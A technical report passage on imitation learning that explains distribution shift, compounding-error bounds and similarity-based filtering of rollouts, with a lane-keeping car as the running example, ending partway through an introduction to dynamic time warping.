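# Keeping a Learning Agent Close to Expert Demonstrations: Distribution Shift and Similarity-Based Filtering of Rollouts

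## What are expert demonstrations, online rollouts and similarity filters?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task from recordings of an expert doing it. Engineers use it for robot arms, drones and cars. It has become the dominant approach in driving, according to *DriveMLP* (2026), because it scales well to the large stock of recorded human driving. A well-known weakness is that the trained program's small mistakes lead it into situations the recordings do not cover, where it makes larger ones. Some remedies measure how far the program's behaviour has moved from the expert's and act on the result.

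### The vocabulary, with a car as the example

Take a car that has to keep its lane on a motorway, and an hour of recorded human driving for it to learn from. A *state* describes the situation at one moment: how far the car sits from the lane centre, which way it points, how fast it goes. (Real systems usually get camera images, which reveal the state only in part.) An *action* is the response, here a steering angle. A *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, nowadays almost always a neural network. Let a policy drive, write down what happens, and the result is a *trajectory*:

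$$\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T)$$

The number of steps, $T$, is the *horizon*. At ten steps a second, a one-minute drive has a horizon of 600.

*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (Santana, 2025) treats "rollout" and "trajectory" as synonyms, but this report distinguishes two kinds of trajectory. A *demonstration* is a trajectory produced by the expert, here the human driver. A *rollout* is a trajectory that the learner produces by acting for itself, on the road or in a simulator. A rollout is *online* if it is collected while the learner is training or in use.

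The simplest way to learn from demonstrations is *behaviour cloning*. It cuts them into $M$ separate pairs of state and expert action, shuffles the pairs, and adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ until the network's steering angle $\mu(s_j,\theta)$ comes close to the human's angle $a_j$ on average:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} \lVert a_j - \mu(s_j,\theta)\rVert^2$$

An hour of driving at ten steps a second gives 36,000 such pairs. The sum does not depend on which state followed which, so training does not account for where a wrong steering angle would have taken the car.

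*Reinforcement learning* needs no expert. The programmer defines a reward, such as one point for every step inside the lane and a large penalty for leaving it, and the learner tries actions and shifts towards those that earned more. It can learn from the consequences of its mistakes, but it has to make them first, which is unacceptable on a real motorway. Many methods in this field use reinforcement learning to improve the learner's behaviour and demonstrations to limit what it may try.

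### Open loop and closed loop

Behaviour cloning trains in *open loop*. The network predicts an action for a recorded state, and the next state comes from the recording regardless of the prediction. A deployed policy runs in *closed loop*, where each state results from the policy's earlier actions.

A car that points half a degree away from its lane at 25 metres per second moves sideways by about 22 centimetres every second. The steering error behind that half degree adds very little to an open-loop average, but in closed loop, if nothing corrects it, the car is 65 centimetres off centre after three seconds. If the human in the recordings never strayed more than 30 centimetres from the centre, the policy now has to steer from a *drifted state*, one the demonstrations do not cover. It needs *recovery*, meaning behaviour that brings the car back to the states in the recordings, but it has no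 example of that.

This mismatch between the states in the training data and the states the learner reaches is *distribution shift*. It is more specifically called *covariate shift* when the right action for each state stays the same and only the mix of states changes, as with the car. Errors that lead to more errors in this way are *compounding errors*, and they get worse with a longer horizon. Santana lists many possible sources of the small initial error: a network too small to copy the expert, too few demonstrations, noisy sensors, control delays, and clumsy demonstrations. These can't all be removed, so what matters in practice is what happens after the first error.

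In open-loop testing, the model's actions do not affect later states, as the survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out, so the score doesn't measure how errors accumulate or whether the model recovers from them. A model can also score well on nuScenes, a public collection of recorded drives, by extrapolating the car's current motion, a problem that *LaWanle* (2026) describes as well documented. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (2026), an experiment in a driving simulator, states that a low error on held-out recordings is necessary but not sufficient for good driving.

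Current systems still show the gap. *Lao Siji* (2026) tested the model that ships with openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, in closed loop on 433 simulated scenes. The model scored 0.377 as shipped and 0.907 after further training that included closed-loop driving. Some of that gain probably has little to do with drift, because the shipped model had not been trained on the simulator's images. In a narrower and more useful comparison, where the models' raw plans drove the car, the model trained further in closed loop scored 0.319 higher than the one trained further on recorded data alone, though familiarity with the simulator may account for part of this difference too.

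Behaviour cloning is still useful despite these problems. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, cites tasks that policies trained on human demonstrations solved but the competing reinforcement-learning methods did not. It recommends checking data coverage, training choices and distribution shift before blaming a failure on supervised learning itself.

### ALVINN, an early case

The problem is nearly as old as neural-network driving. ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network that steered a converted Chevrolet van at Carnegie Mellon University in the late 1980s. Retellings often conflate two versions of ALVINN, and the difference between them matters here.

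In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the 1988 network on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads rather than on a human's driving. The pictures showed the road at many positions and angles, and each was labelled with the curve that would bring the van to the road's centre seven metres ahead. TheData therefore included off-centre views with the right correction by design. The van drove at half a metre per second along a 400-metre path through a wood. Pomerleau was already planning to train on live human driving, but warned that examples of accurate driving would not be enough, because the network would also need to learn how to return to the centre after a mistake.

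By 1990, the network was learning from a human driver. A person drove the van for about five minutes at four miles per hour while the network, now with only five hidden units, learned to match camera images to steering directions. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau points out that because the person keeps to the middle of the road, the network never encounters situations from which it must recover, even though it will sometimes stray when it drives on its own.

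To supply the missing states, software shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side or turned by up to six degrees. A simple steering model then labelled each image with the direction that would bring the van back to the point the driver had been aiming for. (*Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, a parallel paper by Pomerleau, describes a simpler version with seven sideways shifts each way in steps of 25 centimetres.) Networks trained this way drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed. Neither paper compares driving with and without the extra images, so ALVINN is weak evidence about the size of the problem, though it is good evidence that its designer understood it.

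The method also depends on being able to compute, from the camera's position and some geometry, both what the camera would have shown from half a metre to the left and what a sensible driver would have done there. This is possible in lane keeping but in few other tasks. Zhang, Karkus and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Loop Supervised Fine-Tuning of Tokenized Traffic Models*, note that hand-made recovery paths are difficult to apply to traffic that includes pedestrians and cyclists, and that they may make the simulated behaviour less realistic.

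Pomerleau trained one ALVINN network on an indistinct dirt road with a clear ditch on the right, and it drove well. When tested in the opposite direction, it swerved from side to side because it had come to rely on the ditch, which was now on the left. This was also distribution shift, but the unfamiliar view came from reversing the direction of travel rather than from the network's own steering errors.

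### The filter loop and four uses of a distance

When nobody can manufacture the missing states, another option is to let the learner act and keep checking its rollouts against the demonstrations. A *similarity filter* is a rule that accepts or rejects rollouts, or parts of them, by their distance to the demonstrations. Its basic loop is short:

1. Run the current policy and record a rollout $\tau$.
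2. Compute a distance from $\tau$ to the demonstrations, for instance to the nearest one: $D(\tau) = \min_i d(\tau, \tau^{(i)})$.
3. Accept the rollout if $D(\tau)$ is below some threshold $\varepsilon$, and reject it otherwise.
4. Update the policy with whatever the accepted and rejected parts contribute, and start again.

For the lane-keeping car, $d$ could be the average gap between two recorded paths. A popular choice is *dynamic time warping* (DTW), which first aligns the two sequences in time, so that a slower drive along the same line still counts as similar.

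The distance can be used in four ways. One is to stop a run in progress. *DEFENDER* (Correia and Alexandre, 2023) does this for reinforcement learning, using a comparison in place of the fixed threshold. It keeps a set of safe demonstrations and a set of unsafe ones, such as runs that ended in a fall. At every step it computes the DTW cost of the trajectory so far against both sets. If the trajectory is closer to the safe set, the proposed action is carried out. If not, the episode ends and the learner receives the lowest reward the task can give, so that it does not try the same thing again. Since the blocked action never happened, a small separate network predicts the state it would have led to, which the learning algorithm needs for its update.

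A filter can also use the distance to discard a rollout after it finishes, keeping it out of the training data. This is the simplest use, but it may be wasteful because it discards most of the rollouts from a learner that drifts often.

A third use is to steer the rollout as it unfolds. Zhang and colleagues do this for simulated road users with a method called CAT-K. At each step, the method takes the policy's $K$ most probable actions and picks the one that brings the simulated road user closest to the *logged trajectory*, the path the real road user took. The rollout then stays near the recording but still consists of actions that are likely under the policy.

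Finally, the distance can set a weight in training, so that data resembling the expert's count for more. RAIL, a method from *How to Mitigate the Distribution Shift Problem in Robotics Control* (2026), trains a *discriminator*, a classifier that tells expert data from other data. It then weights each pair by $d/(1-d)$ in behaviour cloning, where $d$ is the discriminator's output, a score between 0 and 1 rather than a distance. A pair that scores 0.9 gets a weight of 9, and one that scores 0.1 gets about 0.11. RAIL's other data are supplementary demonstrations, but the same weighting would work on rollouts.

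Strictly speaking, only stopping and discarding are filters, because steering and weighting don't accept or reject rollouts. All four methods belong to the same family because they rely on the assumption that closeness to the demonstrations is a good sign.

### Safe while learning, or good afterwards

Papers on these methods pursue two aims, and results about one are easily mistaken for results about the other. One aim is safety during learning, meaning fewer crashes while the agent learns by trial and error. The other is good behaviour from the finished policy when it runs without a filter. DEFENDER's stated aim is safety during learning, and Correia and Alexandre report no separate test with the filter switched off. CAT-K aims to improve the finished policy. It trains the policy in a simulator, where nobody can get hurt, and the finished policy chooses its actions without being steered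 towards a recording.

Achieving the first aim does not guarantee the second. The clearest evidence comes from a related technique, the *safety filter*, which checks each proposed action against a model of what is dangerous and replaces a dangerous action with the nearest safe one. It does not compare actions with demonstrations. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained teams of three simulated robots with such a filter to cross an arena with four obstacles, then removed the filter. With soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, every robot still reached its goal, but 98.3% of the episodes contained a collision.

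They give two reasons. The first is that the learner can credit an outcome to the wrong action. In the car example, the policy outputs a violent swerve, the filter turns it into a gentle correction, and the learner attributes the good outcome to the swerve. The second is that the filter prevents near-collisions, so the training data contain none. Switching to a different algorithm and learning only from the actions the robots executed cut collisions to 8.0%. Adding artificial near-collision states, each labelled with the filter's output, cut them to zero in the training setting. Without those states, both algorithms collided in every episode once the team grew to 16 robots.

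We can only infer how much of this applies to similarity filters. The bookkeeping problem should mostly disappear when a filter ends the run instead of swapping the action, especially if it also gives a bad reward, as in DEFENDER. The problem of missing states should remain. A filter that stops the car half a metre off centre produces no data from 60 centimetres off, so it recreates ALVINN's difficulty by design.

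One reply is to keep the filter on after training. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) acknowledge in *Safety Filtering While Training* that an agent may come to depend on its filter and perform poorly without it, but they don't count this as a problem if the filter is also present in use. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) and *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also keep the filter on. In the latter, the filter intervenes throughout training and the policy learns to avoid triggering it. This approach is reasonable for a safety filter, which needs only the current state and a model of the danger. It doesn't work for a filter that needs a logged trajectory of the same scene, because a new road has no log.

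The other response is to train the policy so that it no longer needs the filter. Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, filter the actions during training and add a reward for proposing actions that need no correction. Their humanoid robot then climbed stairs and avoided obstacles with the filter off. Gadipudi and colleagues tried the method on their own task. Collisions occurred in at most 4% of episodes with one robot, but in 23% to 67% with three robots that had to manage momentum. The comparison is a little unfair to CBF-RL, because Gadipudi and colleagues were testing it as a rival to their own method and had rebuilt it on a different learning algorithm from the one Yang and colleagues used.

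## Why does a policy trained on demonstrations drift into unfamiliar states?

Ordinary supervised learning assumes that the examples a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that a policy running in closed loop violates this assumption. They proved that the resulting error can grow with the square of the horizon, and much of the later theory is about when this happens.

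### The quadratic bound

Let $\pi^*$ be the expert and $\hat\pi$ the learner. Each step of a run has a cost between 0 and 1, and $J(\pi)$ is the expected total cost of a run of $T$ steps under policy $\pi$. Let $\varepsilon_t$ be the probability that the learner, placed at step $t$ of an expert run, would choose a different action from the expert. The error rate $\varepsilon$ is the average of these probabilities over the run, so they sum to $T\varepsilon$. From here on, $\varepsilon$ no longer stands for a filter's threshold. Behaviour cloning trains the learner to make $\varepsilon$ small, and a test on held-out demonstrations estimates it.

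Now start the learner and the expert in the same state, with the same gusts of wind and the same traffic. Their runs are identical until the learner first picks a different action. That happens at step $t$ with probability at most $\varepsilon_t$, because up to that moment the learner is still on the expert's path. After it, nothing is known about how the learner behaves, so the proof assumes the worst, a cost of 1 at step $t$ and at each of the $T-t$ steps that remain. Adding this up over all the steps at which the first mistake could come gives

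$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\,(T-t+1)\;\le\;T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\varepsilon_t\;=\;T^2\varepsilon$$

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011) restate the 2010 theorem in this form in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The full $T^2\varepsilon$ requires all the errors to fall on the first step, when the most steps remain. If the learner is equally likely to err at every step, the first sum is $\varepsilon T(T+1)/2$, which is about half as large but still quadratic in $T$.

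Because the cost of a step is at most 1, one mistake can add at most $T$ to the total cost. If a crash costs a thousand times more than a second of poor lane keeping, the bound still holds after rescaling, but it is a thousand times looser in units of poor lane keeping. Counting any different action as a full error (the *0-1 loss*) ensures that the two runs are identical up to the first mistake. This loss suits the buttons of a game controller but is awkward for steering angles. The bound is pessimistic because $\varepsilon$ is measured on the expert's states. A low error rate there doesn't constrain the learner's actions elsewhere, so the proof has to assume the maximum cost in every other state.

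Without further assumptions, the bound must grow quadratically with $T$. Ross and colleagues cite an example from the 2010 paper in which the learner's cost is exactly $(1-\varepsilon T)J(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$. This learner errs only on the first step, with probability $\varepsilon T$, and if it does, it incurs the maximum cost on every step of the run.

### A mistake that ruins the rest of the run

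Suppose that a car drives beside a ditch. At each step on the road the learner makes a mistake with probability $\varepsilon = 0.01$. A mistake puts the car in the ditch, where that step and every later one cost 1. The expert never makes the mistake and pays nothing. The learner is in the ditch by step $t$ with probability $1-(1-\varepsilon)^t$, so its expected cost is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[1-(1-\varepsilon)^t\right]\;=\;T-\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\left(1-(1-\varepsilon)^T\right)}{\varepsilon}$$

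If there is no ditch and the car returns to its lane one step after each mistake, a mistake adds cost only at the step where it occurs, so the expected cost is $\varepsilon T$.

| Horizon $T$ | Mistake ruins every remaining step | Mistake costs only its own step | Bound $T^2\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 100 | 37 | 1 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 901 | 10 | 10,000 |

Lengthening a run from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the cost by 70 with the ditch and by 10 without it. With the ditch, the growth slows in longer runs. In a run of 1,000 steps, the car almost certainly ends up in the ditch, typically within the first hundred or so steps, and each step after that adds a cost of about 1. The bound at that length is 10,000, which is useless because a run of 1,000 steps cannot reach that cost.

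Quadratic growth therefore applies to runs that are short compared with $1/\varepsilon$, as a well-trained policy's runs are. In the one-minute motorway drive of 600 steps, a policy that errs once in 10,000 steps loses about 18 steps on average if mistakes are permanent, and 0.06 if they last one step. The 18-step average comes entirely from the 6% of drives that contain a mistake, which lose about half their steps on average, while the other 94% lose none.

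Many tasks fall in between. Ross and colleagues also cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program learns to predict each item in a sequence from the previous one, but in use must rely on its own previous prediction. A second error can cancel the first. With the same 1% error rate, their formula gives 0.52 expected mistakes in 10 steps and 29 in 100, so mistakes still grow almost quadratically at first, even though some errors cancel by accident.

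### The learner must know how to repair its mistakes

Ross and colleagues also prove a linear bound. It needs two quantities. One is $u$, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. The other is $\varepsilon'$, the learner's error rate on the states that it reaches by itself. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)\;\le\;J(\pi^*)+u\,T\,\varepsilon'$$

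The proof compares runs in which the learner chooses the first $k$ actions and the expert chooses the rest. The expert chooses every action when $k=0$, and the learner does when $k=T$. Raising $k$ by one gives the learner one more decision, in a state produced by its own earlier actions, and the expert still chooses every action after that. This adds no loss if the two would have chosen the same action, and at most $u$ otherwise. Summing over the $T$ changes gives the bound.

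When the expert can get back to normal within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant. For example, if the effect of a mistake halves at every step, its effects add up to at most $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. In the ditch, however, $u$ is as large as $T$ and the bound is quadratic again. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) warn in *How to Guide Your Learner* that risk-sensitive tasks often violate the assumption that $u$ is small, which requires every suboptimal action to do little harm.

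The bound does not guarantee that cloning is safe when mistakes are repairable, because $\varepsilon'$, the error rate on the learner's own states, can be much larger than $\varepsilon$, the error rate on the expert's states. Suppose the ditch is replaced by a hard shoulder from which one turn of the wheel brings the car back, and a step costs 1 when the learner's action is wrong. The expert would recover at once, so $u=1$. But the recordings never show the shoulder, and suppose the learner carries straight on once it gets there. Over 100 steps it makes 37 wrong choices on average, exactly as many as the steps it lost to the ditch, so its error rate is 37% on its own states, compared with 1% on the expert's.

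Behaviour cloning reduces the learner's error on the states the expert visits (1%), but whether total error grows only linearly with the length of the task depends on the learner's error on the states it reaches itself (37%). Ross and colleagues propose a training method, DAgger, that lowers this second error by asking the expert what to do in those states.

### Feedback through the policy's own inputs

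A car can also drift into unfamiliar states without leaving its lane if its policy takes its own previous action as an input, as many do, partly to keep the control smooth. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, describe a car that learns from recordings to stop at a yellow light. In the recordings, the previous action predicts the current one almost perfectly. At ten steps a second, three seconds of braking gives 30 consecutive "brake" labels, and the rule "repeat the last action" gets 29 of them right. A policy that follows this rule looks excellent on held-out recordings. When the policy drives the car, however, one mistaken touch of the brake becomes the next step's input, and the car keeps braking. Spencer and colleagues list reports of such latching in both steering and braking from 2006 onwards.

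De Haan and co-authors had earlier blamed *causal confusion*, in which the network mistakes something that accompanies the expert's decision for its cause. Spencer and colleagues think the problem is covariate shift again. In the experiments, the learner could observe every relevant variable, so plain cloning would have found the right rule with unlimited data from all situations. On their account, the data were too few or the network too limited, and the errors were concentrated at the rare moments when the action changes. They concede that no amount of data would help if something hidden from the learner influenced the expert. The disagreement is partly about terminology, but it affects the remedy, since more varied data help only if the learner can see what the expert responded to.

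### Easy, Goldilocks and hard problems

Cloning often works on long tasks, which would rarely happen if a small error rate led to a loss of $T^2\varepsilon$ on every problem. Spencer and colleagues explain this by dividing imitation problems into three regimes.

A problem is *easy* if some setting of the learner's network reproduces the expert exactly, a condition called *realisability*. With more data, $\varepsilon$ then approaches zero, and so does its product with $T^2$. The advice in this case is to collect a lot of data and use a large enough network.

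A problem is *hard* if no policy available to the learner reproduces the expert and the learner reaches some states that the expert never visits. The learner may fail to match the expert because its network is too small or because the camera does not show what the driver saw. Some error then remains no matter how much the expert is recorded, and the recordings contain no examples of how to recover from the unvisited states. Error growth of order $T^2\varepsilon$ is unavoidable unless the learner can query the expert again.

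The *Goldilocks* regime has the same imperfect learner, but the expert does visit every state the learner reaches, if only occasionally. Let $C$ be the largest ratio between how often the learner is in a state and how often the expert is. The learner's error rate on its own states can then be at most $C\varepsilon$. Putting that into the linear bound, and keeping the quadratic one as a ceiling, gives

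$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi^*)\;\le\;\min\left(T\,C\,u\,\varepsilon,\;T^2\varepsilon\right)$$

Suppose the human driver is 60 centimetres off centre for one moment in 1,000 and the learner for one in 20. Then $C$ is at least 50. If it is exactly 50 and a mistake takes at most five steps to repair, $Cu$ is 250, and for the 600-step drive the new bound is 2.4 times lower than the quadratic one. That is a modest gain from data that already contain some recoveries. Spencer and colleagues can do better with algorithms called ALICE, which need a simulator but no new answers from the expert. The algorithms use the simulator to find out which states the learner reaches, then correct the training loss for the mismatch between those states and the expert's. Under further assumptions, this removes $C$ from the bound, leaving it of order $T\varepsilon$. The researchers suspect that many real problems are of the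 Goldilocks kind, but call this speculation.

Spencer and colleagues' finding about benchmarks is less speculative. They retested tasks common in imitation-learning papers and found that plain behaviour cloning, with no restriction on the network, solves them well, so the tasks are easy in the sense above. This contradicted earlier papers, and Spencer and colleagues suggest that methodological flaws had made the tasks look like tests of compounding error. Any drift remedy whose main evidence is a high score on such a benchmark therefore deserves caution, because there may have been little drift to correct.

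It is a strong assumption that a network copying a human can represent the human's policy exactly (realisability). *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) drops this assumption and still attributes behaviour cloning's failure to quadratically compounding errors. It proves that learners that interact with the environment can avoid this growth efficiently under a weaker condition on the policy class.

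### Fixed error rate or fixed number of demonstrations

Where realisability holds, cloning can do better than the classic bound suggests. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the *log loss*, which penalises a policy by $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the expert's action. Language models train on the same loss. They showed that the number of demonstrations required for a given performance need not depend on the horizon if the learner's policy class contains the expert, the total reward over a run stays within a fixed range, and the class is not too complex.

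A simplified case shows where the horizon goes. Let the expert be deterministic and let the learner choose from a list of $N$ deterministic policies that includes the expert. It keeps any policy that agrees with all $n$ demonstrations at every step. (Log loss has the same effect here, since a deterministic policy gives a wrong action probability zero and receives an infinite penalty.) Consider a policy that would deviate from the expert somewhere in a run with probability greater than $p$. It survives one demonstration with probability below $1-p$, and all $n$ with probability below $e^{-pn}$. Allowing for $N$ candidates and a chance $\delta$ of bad luck, the surviving policy deviates in at most a fraction

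$$p=\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}$$

of runs. The horizon doesn't appear. With a million candidates, $\delta=0.01$ and 1,000 demonstrations, $p$ is 1.8%. If a run counts only as a success or a failure, 1.8% is the most that the learner can lose. If every step can cost 1, it can lose at most $pT$, which grows linearly.

This result is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's because they hold the error rate per step fixed as the horizon grows, while Foster and colleagues hold the number of demonstrations fixed. Longer demonstrations contain more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step can fall roughly as $1/T$, which cancels one factor of $T$. The cancellation depends on every step providing data about the same rule. If the policy has separate parameters for each step, $\ln N$ for its class grows with $T$ and the quadratic dependence returns, as Foster and colleagues also find. Experts who choose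 randomly between actions need a separate analysis, which gives different rates.

### Steering angles are never exactly right

The motorway car fits neither result, because its actions are continuous. A policy that steers 2.01 degrees where the human steered 2.00 has made an error under the 0-1 loss. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a curve-fitting example. From $n$ noise-free samples of a function that doesn't change too fast, a learner can predict the function to within about $1/n$, but its expected 0-1 loss is still 1. For such actions $\varepsilon=1$, and the resulting bound of $T^2$ is uninformative. The log-loss result also fails, because it relies on an equivalent way of measuring error. Rounding the angles to a grid makes exact agreement possible again, but the rounding error can then compound.

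The growth they prove for continuous actions is exponential, in a setting that looks safe. The expert is smooth and deterministic. The system is stable in a strong sense, which means that the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both when nobody steers and when the expert does. The learner doesn't know the system's dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues construct families of such problems in which some learner can bring its error on the expert's states down to order $\varepsilon_n$ with $n$ demonstrations, while every learner that returns a *simple* policy has an error in use of at least the order of

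$$\min\left\{1.05^{T}\,\varepsilon_n,\;\frac{1}{ML^2}\right\}$$

A simple policy is smooth, looks only at the current state, and adds no randomness that varies from state to state. $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy can be. The second term caps the guaranteed error. The factor $1.05^T$ is about 130 at 100 steps and 17,000 at 200. The result doesn't depend on how the learner uses the recordings, so it also applies to reinforcement learning from recorded data.

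A toy example, simpler than their construction, shows how stability can fail to protect the learner. Let $x$ be a car's offset from the lane centre, and suppose it halves at every step if nobody steers. In car A, a steering input $u$ is added to the new position; in car B, it is subtracted. An expert in car A steers $u=-x$, so the next position is $0.5x-x=-0.5x$. An expert in car B steers $u=+x$ and gets the same result, so both experts halve the size of the offset at every step. If the expert from car A drives car B, however, the next position is $0.5x+x=1.5x$. An offset of one centimetre then grows to 58 centimetres after ten steps and 33 metres after twenty.

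A learner whose recordings never leave the centre line cannot tell which car it is driving. In the toy case it could play safe by not steering, but Simchowitz and colleagues design their problems so that doing nothing is a poor imitation of the expert on the recorded states. The learner therefore has to act, and any policy it picks will amplify small errors in one of the two possible systems. So the recordings may lack both examples of recovery and the information about the system that the learner would need to work out a recovery itself.

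In a simulation of one such system, a network trained with the squared-error loss drifted badly. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from a random start, drifted less. It drifted even less when it predicted chunks of four or eight actions and executed each chunk without observing the state in between. All the learned policies eventually did worse than random inputs or no input, because the effects of disturbances that don't depend on the system's state die out. The system was built to be difficult, but the result shows that a policy's learned response to the state can cause the error to grow.

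The theorem has exceptions. Chunked, non-smooth and diffusion policies are not simple and can avoid the error growth in this particular construction. If the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path, errors compound only to a limited extent under plain cloning. ALVINN's shifted camera images created such a spread artificially. If the system may be unstable, however, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential error growth. These results all concern the worst problem in a family, so they don't tell us whether lane keeping, or any other given task, is one of the bad cases.

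### How much trained systems drift

Language-model agents take discrete actions and read very long inputs. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured drift in agents that fix software bugs over dozens of turns by reading files, running commands and editing code. The students, two open models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, had learned by behaviour cloning from runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. The agents read their whole history before each turn, so the history counts as part of the state.

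Lauffer and colleagues picked ten bugs at random and collected 50 rollouts from each model. An embedding model, a network that maps similar texts to nearby points, turned the history at each turn into a vector of 4,096 numbers. They then compared the students' vectors with the expert's, turn by turn, using the *Fréchet distance*. This fits a normal distribution to each group of vectors, with means $\mu_1,\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1,\Sigma_2$, and computes

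$$\lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert^2+\operatorname{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

The distance between two groups is zero when they have the same centre and spread. The distance between student and expert dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising more slowly. The distance between random subsets of the expert's runs stayed very low.

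That baseline matters because each comparison fitted a distribution to only ten vectors, and the expert's subsets went through the same procedure. But a history contains everything the student wrote earlier, so a constant difference in style might add up to a growing distance even if the student isn't getting worse. Runs also end at different times, and those still going at turn 40 may be mostly the ones that got stuck. The measurement is good evidence that the students' inputs move away from the expert's, but weaker evidence that this movement causes their failures. The proposed remedy, in which the expert takes over partway through a student's run, is based on the assumption that the movement does cause them.

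*Trust Guided Decision Transformer* (Gautam, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) uses prediction error to gauge how unfamiliar a policy's recent states are. A decision transformer is a sequence model that chooses each action based on recent states, recent actions and the reward it should still collect. It learns from recorded runs, not all of them by experts. Gautam and colleagues trained a separate small network, the *probe*, to predict the next state on the same recordings, and then froze it. They averaged the probe's error over recent steps and set a threshold at the 95th percentile of this average on held-out recordings. A policy that stayed in familiar states would exceed the threshold on about 5% of steps.

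The plain decision transformer exceeded it on 45.2% of steps in a medium-sized simulated maze, 38.6% in a smaller maze, and 12.1% in a task where a one-legged robot hops forward and the recordings include expert runs. In the medium maze, the error stayed high for long stretches and violations became more frequent over the episode, as one would expect if errors were compounding.

It is less clear how much this drift hurts performance. On the benchmark's scale, where 100 is roughly expert level, the hopping robot scored 107.6 even though 12.1% of its steps exceeded the error threshold. In the medium maze, an improved version of the model scored 56.3, with 30.1% of steps above the threshold. Cutting its history back to the latest step whenever the prediction error was high lowered that share to 11.5% but raised the score only to 58.2. A more selective rule kept as much history as the prediction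 error allowed, then chose among the remaining options by estimated value. It scored 68.6, with 8.6% of steps above the threshold, while choosing by estimated value alone scored 60.1. For the hopping robot, the same rule roughly halved the share of steps above the threshold but left the score unchanged. Prediction error is also an indirect measure of unfamiliarity, since some states are harder to predict than others.

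Robot policies commonly predict a chunk of actions and carry out several of them before using new camera images. The number carried out is the *execution horizon*. Success usually peaks at an intermediate horizon, and a common explanation is that fewer decisions leave fewer chances for errors to compound. If so, reducing compounding error should make short horizons best. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tests this explanation and finds it incomplete.

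Zeng and colleagues tested this on a simulated task in which a robot picks up a table leg, inserts it and screws it in. The policy saw the two latest camera frames, predicted 15 actions and executed between 1 and 15 of them (the execution horizon). With 100 demonstrations from a scripted expert that acted only on what the policy could also see, a horizon of 4 worked best, which fits the compounding explanation. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 shifted the results only slightly further in favour of short horizons. Three rounds of 40 expert corrections also produced only a slight shift.

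Changing the expert had a much larger effect. Human demonstrators pause, and they line up a part several times before inserting it, for reasons that can't be inferred from two frames. When the researchers added such habits to the scripted expert, intermediate execution horizons again performed best, and the expert corrections no longer noticeably changed which horizon was best. Policies that replanned often would hover over the table leg, repeating alignment movements that each resembled the expert's, and never pick it up. The robot may be in a familiar position and lack only the memory of how long it has been there, so this failure is not drift in the sense of the theorems above.

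Results from policies with more memory support this reading. With 1,000 demonstrations from the expert with humanlike habits, policies that received 12 to 20 frames and executed fewer than four actions at a time succeeded in up to 93.2% of trials. The best two-frame policy executed six actions at a time and succeeded in 90.6%. The difference is small, but with more memory, the best number of actions to execute at a time also fell in three other simulated tasks and two real-world ones.

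Zhang and co-workers (not the group behind CAT-K) had reported the opposite on a tool-hanging task, where long execution horizons still helped even though the expert was deterministic and had no hidden habits. Zeng and colleagues suspect that the training set was small, or that filtering out the expert's failures, about 30% of its attempts, made the remaining demonstrations depend on history. They haven't tested either suggestion on that task, and their direct comparison of the two explanations covers only the table leg.

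## How is the similarity between a rollout and a demonstration measured?

The formula in a similarity filter determines whether timing matters. The robot that hovered over the table leg was in a position an expert had also been in, but it was far from where the expert was after the same number of steps. The usual formula, dynamic time warping (DTW), compares positions in order but disregards how long the robot spends at each one. Sakoe and Chiba published it in 1978 for recognising spoken words, which people say at different speeds.

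### The DTW table

Suppose a gripper slides along a rail and the expert's positions, in centimetres, are 0, 1, 2, 3. The learner waits one step before moving, so its rollout is 0, 0, 1, 2, 3. Adding up the distances between the two at each of the first four steps gives $0+1+1+1=3$ cm, although the gripper followed the expert's path exactly.

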